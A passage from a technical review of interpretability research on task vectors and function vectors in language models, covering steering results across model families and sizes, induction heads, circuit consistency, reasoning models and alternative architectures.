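| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing random directions reduced performance by only 2 to 3 per cent. This is strong evidence that these small models have two separate mechanisms, so a model may still be able to learn the same kind of task from context after a task vector is removed.

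The evidence from language models is much weaker. In 12 models with up to 8 billion parameters, hidden states for familiar word tasks moved towards the matching task vector as the prompt gained examples. The researchers also tested unnatural variants of the same tasks, which applied a transformation to the input or the answer. For these, the hidden states stayed nearly at right angles to the task vectors. Gemma 3 4B was an exception. The researchers didn't intervene on these states. Also, in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any unrelated vector is nearly at right angles to a few chosen ones.

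They also found a task with no task vector as they define it. They hid a balanced string of brackets among random symbols, so that the model had to remember which brackets were still open. The hidden state seemed to record the whole sequence of brackets so far, and it didn't separate into one part for the task and one for the current token. A task that depends on a long and detailed history may therefore have no single direction to extract.

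### Multi-step reasoning and long answers

Nearly all the positive results above are for answers of one or a few tokens. Tikhonov's translated sentence shows that a vector can start a longer answer, but translation applies the same operation throughout. Yang and colleagues report that their learned vectors also work for longer answers. They tested this with questions that each offer a short-sighted choice and one with better long-term rewards, so the vector has to carry a preference rather than a sequence of steps.

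*CoT Vectors* (2025) applies task vectors to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It extracts the vectors by taking the difference between hidden states for texts with and without these steps. Their effect varied erratically from layer to layer, whereas the effect for word tasks has a broad peak in the middle layers. The researchers also trained vectors as an alternative to extracting them.

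A trained vector can improve reasoning scores largely by changing how the model starts its answer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained one vector at a time at different layers and measured accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks. The vector at the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin with words such as "To" or "Step". Putting one of those words at the start of the answer was enough to gain 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. Most of the vector's benefit therefore came from an opening that led the model to write worked steps, which it could already do. This explanation doesn't cover vectors at earlier layers, which acted differently.

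*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its vector from the model's own reasoning on 100 mathematics problems. It compares hidden states at selected boundaries in the text with states elsewhere, keeps only the stable boundaries, and removes directions related to the content of the problem. It then tests the vector on 500 new problems. As in the other experiments on reasoning, the prompt states the problem and the vector changes only how the model solves it. A function vector for antonyms, by contrast, has to supply the task itself, and none of these experiments tests whether a vector can do that for a task with several dependent steps.

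## Whether findings hold across model families and sizes

Todd and colleagues built working function vectors for GPT-J from ten of its 448 attention heads. A claim that this result carries over to another model, such as Mistral 7B, could mean any of four things:

- The same procedure produces a vector that works.
- The vector works at a similar depth in the network.
- The same kind of attention head matters.
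- The model uses the same circuit, with the same steps in the same order.

A model can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. An auditor who wants to steer a new model only needs the procedure to work, but reusing a circuit found in a smaller model requires much more.

### The procedures in 36 models

Most papers on task vectors cover only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and each of French, Spanish, German and Italian.

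For each model and task, they built a function vector from prompts with ten examples and a vector of Hendel's kind from prompts with five. They injected each vector into zero-shot prompts, trying every layer in turn. For function vectors, they also varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and multiplied the vector by factors from 0.5 to 64. They then compared the best result with what the same model achieves with examples:

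recovery = highest zero-shot accuracy with the vector / accuracy with five examples

Recovery is a model's accuracy with its best vector divided by its own few-shot accuracy. If a model names 80 per cent of capitals with five examples and 60 per cent with its best vector (invented numbers), the recovery is 0.75. Because of this division, a model's poor German, for example, doesn't lower the vector's score.

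The table shows the share of model–task pairs that passed each level of recovery.

| Vector | 50% of five-shot accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after the search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Hendel's vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even after the search, function vectors failed to recover half of the few-shot accuracy in about a quarter of the pairs. The true figures are probably a little worse. A model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads has 2,048 combinations of settings, and the best result from that many on 50 test words will be partly due to luck. Results also depend heavily on the threshold for success. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steering succeeded in 68 of 72 combinations of task and model, but the threshold was an accuracy of 10 per cent.

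Translation out of English was the hardest task for function vectors in many models. Size helped with Hendel's vectors, which worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. But it didn't guarantee success with function vectors, which did especially badly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On average, post-training made function vectors work better and Hendel's vectors work worse.

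Da Silva and colleagues blame the assumptions behind the methods. One assumption, behind function vectors, is that a few heads carry the task. For the capitals task in GPT-J, two heads were nearly enough. In Mistral 7B (version 0.3), the capitals vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. A second assumption, behind both methods, is that the model will respond to the vector at some layer, but in some models no layer worked.

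It is still unclear why the models differ. The researchers compared the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, activation function and several other features, and found no pattern. They suspect that the amount and quality of training data play a part, but they didn't have the resources for controlled experiments.

### Missing vectors or poor settings

An extraction may fail because the model has no single vector for the task, or because the researcher looked for it in the wrong way. The table above gives some evidence that poor settings caused some of the failures. With default settings, 53 per cent of pairs fell short of half the few-shot accuracy, and after the search only 24 per cent did. The default number of heads was also rather low, at most 16 for models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas Todd and colleagues had used 20 to 50 in Llama 2 models of that size.

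The search also fixed some choices, such as putting the heads' summed output into a single layer. When Adler and colleagues instead injected each head's vector at its own layer, average accuracy rose from 0.442 to 0.570 over 72 paired comparisons. Dong and colleagues found that injecting Hendel's kind of vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt, rather than only the last, improved accuracy in both Pythia 12B and Llama 13B.

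The Mistral result may also reflect a poor ranking of the heads. If patching ranks useful heads too low, they join the vector late, and the task seems to be spread over 128 heads when far fewer would be enough. This is quite possible, because a different ranking doubled the accuracy of the past-tense vector in Gemma-2-2B.

A method can fail to capture a task vector that a model does have, as happened with Pythia 2.8B. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors, which are sums of attention head outputs, to prompts with shuffled answers in 12 models. This restored most of the lost accuracy in nearly all of them, with Pythia 2.8B as the exception. Hendel and colleagues had already extracted working task vectors from Pythia 2.8B by copying the whole hidden state.

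Training a vector shows whether a model can respond to one at all. Yang and colleagues studied eight models, including Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B. At a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, their learned vectors scored more than twice as high as extracted ones. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested 18 models from seven families, with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained one vector per layer and added it at every token position, using the same vectors for every input. On 17 tasks that test knowledge and reasoning, average accuracy was 62.0 per cent without adaptation, 74.5 per cent with LoRA and 74.6 per cent with the vectors. Each model's average with the vectors was within 1.1 points of its average with LoRA, so models in all seven families can use a constant vector.

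This is weaker support for extraction than it looks, because the vectors Gröger and colleagues trained also did as well as LoRA on an arbitrary table pairing words with answers, which no model could have learned beforehand. Training can therefore put new information into a vector as well as bring out what the model already knows.

They also split the change that worked examples make to the hidden states into a part common to all inputs and a part that varies with the input. For LoRA, the common part alone kept about 85 per cent of the gain. For worked examples it kept less, and it pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. Worked examples thus seem to act partly through changes that depend on the query, which no single extracted vector can reproduce. If models differ in how much they rely on such changes, the same extraction would succeed in some and fail in others, even with ideal settings.

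*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that tuning would fix everything. It classifies the failures of steering vectors for three families of concepts by the hidden state. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90 per cent of failures, the hidden state pointed away from the steering direction. The paper interprets this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt, but a badly chosen direction could produce the same pattern.

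On this evidence, poor settings account for a large share of the failures, but probably not all. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training vectors for the pairs of model and task where Da Silva and colleagues' extraction failed.

### Depth

Hendel and colleagues found the best layer near the middle in three sizes of LLaMA. In 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, Yin and Steinhardt found most function vector heads a little past the early-to-middle layers. This pattern is only approximate, and Da Silva and colleagues found that the best layer varied widely across models and tasks. The middle of the network is a sensible place to start a search, but a layer number copied from another model would often be a poor choice, because Hendel's vectors often worked well at their best layer and poorly on average over all layers.

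Similar depth is also weak evidence that the same heads are involved. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, the heads that most affect the answer and the heads whose outputs best follow the concept have similar profiles across layers but are mostly different.

### Induction heads

Induction heads complete repetitions. When "Ada" recurs in a text that has already mentioned "Ada Lovelace", an induction head attends to "Lovelace" and raises the probability that it comes next. To score a head, Yin and Steinhardt generate 50 random tokens and repeat the sequence. At each repeated token, they measure the share of the head's attention that goes to the token that followed it the first time. Because the tokens are random, meaning and grammar can't help predict the next one, so a head that scores close to 1 is responding to the repetition.

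*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads are behind in-context learning in general. Part of the evidence came from small transformers with no MLPs. In those with two or three layers, induction heads appeared during training just as in-context learning improved, measured by how much better the model predicted late tokens in a text than early ones. The paper notes that, oddly, removing most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning by this measure. Those heads help with ordinary prediction, and damaging it leaves more room for context to improve predictions.

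Yin and Steinhardt instead measured accuracy on few-shot prompts, in models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. As they removed more of the strongest heads of either kind, up to 20 per cent of all heads, the two losses in accuracy became more similar because the two lists of heads overlapped more. When they left the top heads of the other kind in place, only the removal of function vector heads reduced accuracy clearly more than random removal in models above a billion parameters.

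In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the two kinds of head matter about equally for few-shot accuracy, but the difference between them grows with model size. This may explain why earlier research, much of it on very small models, gave induction heads such a central role. The evidence for this trend comes mostly from Pythia and GPT-2, since Llama 2 was tested in only one size, and no model larger than 7 billion parameters was tested.

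The average indirect effect of patching a single function vector head has no clear relation to model size. It was highest in the 1- and 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models and very low in Llama 2 7B, even though function vectors work in that model. Researchers therefore can't use this measure to compare how much two models rely on these heads.

### How the heads develop during training

Yin and Steinhardt compared eight checkpoints, saved at different points in training, for each of seven sizes of Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens of text. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time induction heads appeared, so the earliest few-shot ability can't depend on mature function vector heads.

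Many heads changed from induction heads to function vector heads. Their induction scores were high at first, then fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps the model learn the more effective function vector mechanism, which then replaces induction in these heads.

Yin and Steinhardt also consider that induction heads that become function vector heads may keep doing induction while taking on a second function, so that their attention only looks less like induction. They think this explanation fits less well, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy considerably. But the idea that induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had a high induction score. They leave to future work the experiment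 of removing induction heads during training, which would show whether function vector heads can form without them.

### The same circuit in a larger model

The best-known study of whether circuits carry over to other model sizes is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at each of 154 points in training. They scored every connection with a gradient method and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. The four tasks were the names task, the greater-than task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name.

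Models of different sizes learned these tasks after similar amounts of text, but the attention heads responsible changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the right name after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held up.

The researchers then asked whether the algorithm had survived these changes. They worked out the circuit for the names task in the trained 160-million model, which has three steps:

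1. Some heads detect which name occurs twice.
2. Other heads pass this information to the last position.
3. The final heads copy the name that occurs once or suppress the repeated one.

For each step, the known heads' share is the effect of disabling them divided by the effect of disabling everything that could act at that point. If disabling the known heads lowered the score by 3 and disabling all the candidates lowered it by 4 (invented numbers), their share would be 75 per cent. The measured shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step. They stayed fairly steady through training and were also high in the larger models.

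That is good evidence that the main steps of this circuit exist at several sizes, but weaker evidence that the circuits are the same. The measures come from the smallest model, so they can confirm its steps in a larger model but can't reveal extra routes there. With a share of 50 per cent, such routes could exist. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components, depending on the task. The 160-million-parameter model also lacked one type of head that the others use to detect the repeated name. Tigges and colleagues point out that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms, and that they studied only one model family.

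The same kind of attention head can have opposite effects in different model families. GPT-2 small and Pythia both have heads that suppress an already mentioned name. These heads hurt the answer in GPT-2 small, where they lower the right name's score, but help in Pythia, where they lower the wrong name's score.

Later findings also hold in some models but not others. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) studies models that miscount repeated words. In three models from different families, a probe can read the count from the hidden states until a late MLP writes a wrong answer. This MLP lies 85 to 93 per cent of the way through the network in all three. In a larger model with 36 layers, the failure occurs at another stage. Attention picks out a different word among the repeated ones, such as a "banana" among "apples", but this never corrects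 the count.

For few-shot tasks, the closest evidence is from Bakalova and colleagues. The connections between token positions that they selected in Gemma-2-2B also worked in the two larger Gemma 2 models, so information takes similar routes through the prompt at all three sizes. This doesn't show that similar heads carry the information. Tigges and colleagues followed heads from one model size to another for the names task, but no study seems to have done this for the heads behind a task vector.

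### Reasoning models

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *AlgoTrace*, applied function vector methods to the ordinary Phi-4, Llama 3 8B, several Qwen3 models and Phi-4-Reasoning, which has extra training to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. One of the problems they gave the models was to find a short route through a set of cities.

They grouped the hidden states from the model's written reasoning into 50 clusters and used the surrounding text to work out what the model was doing in each, such as looking for the nearest city. For each cluster, they averaged the outputs of 35 heads, about 2 per cent of the total, chosen with Todd's patching procedure. Adding this vector made the model perform that operation more often. Vectors from competition mathematics also changed how the model approached the route problem.

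This extends function vectors to reasoning models and suggests that heads that help with in-context learning also carry information about reasoning steps. However, these vectors encode single operations within a solution, and the problem itself is still in the prompt. The experiments also use fairly small models, such as Phi-4, which has about 14 billion parameters.

### Mixture-of-experts models

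A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with several alternatives, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. No published work appears to test task vectors or function vector heads in such a model. Existing work mostly studies what the experts do. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) interprets them one by one, and *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) estimates how much each of the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B contributes to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capitals. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) removes attention heads from both mixture-of-experts and ordinary models, but does so to study stored knowledge.

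Todd's procedure should run on mixture-of-experts models without changes, because they still have ordinary attention heads. The effect of injecting a task vector is harder to predict, because the router chooses experts based on the hidden state. Adding a vector to that state could change which experts process the token as well as what they compute.

### Models with restricted attention or none

Many models restrict attention to save computation. The closest thing to a test on such a model is in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025). The paper studied Hymba, whose attention heads cover only a sliding window of recent tokens, along with other models of around a billion parameters.

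Hymba also contains Mamba units, which carry information forward in a running summary without directly accessing earlier tokens. Zamba2, another hybrid, alternates between attention and Mamba. The researchers scored all the units with Todd's procedure, as if each were an attention head, and added the average outputs of the highest-scoring ones to zero-shot prompts. Attention heads produced nearly all of the benefit in both hybrids, even in Zamba2, where they make up only 192 of 2,560 units.

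Function vectors worked in Mamba, which has no attention, so attention isn't necessary for them. They had little effect in its successor, Mamba2, which also has no attention but can still learn from examples. Wang, Tse and Zhu suspect that Mamba2 uses another mechanism to do so.

In all the model designs, the vectors helped with recalling facts such as capitals, but much less with classifying a passage by sentiment or detecting hate speech. In most of the models, the top heads largely differed between the two types of task.

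We can learn little about sparse attention itself from the Hymba result, because a prompt with ten word pairs probably fits inside the attention window, in which case the restriction removed nothing. There seem to be no published results on task vectors in models that use learned or top-k sparse attention for speed. It would be useful to know whether the remaining attention links in these models are easier to trace than the links in an ordinary model.

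### The largest models tested

| Method | Largest model | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a hidden state (Hendel's vector) | 70 billion | Da Silva and colleagues |
| Injecting a function vector | 70 billion | Todd and colleagues; Da Silva and colleagues |
| Ranking heads by patching | Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | *Causality ≠ Invariance* |
| Training a single task vector | Llama 3, 70 billion | Yang and colleagues |
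| Training one vector per layer | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Gröger and colleagues |
| Cutting connections between examples | Gemma 2, 27 billion | Bakalova and colleagues |
| Separating induction heads from function vector heads | Llama 2, 7 billion | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Retraining a model for sparse attention | OLMo, 7 billion | Draye and colleagues |
| Comparing circuits across sizes | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Tigges and colleagues |
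| Finding circuits of sparse features for few-shot tasks | Gemma 1, 2 billion | Kharlapenko and colleagues |
| Explaining attention through pairs of features | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | Kamath and colleagues |

These are the largest models on which researchers have tried each method, and a method may still do badly on some tasks in them. Researchers have used methods that need only a vector or a ranking of heads on models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They have run most methods that trace the computation only on far smaller models, largely because of the compute required. Tigges and colleagues, for instance, measured the behaviour of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, but left the two largest out of the circuit search to save compute. Apart from Haiku, the evidence about circuits comes mainly from models much smaller than those in which function vectors are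 known to work.
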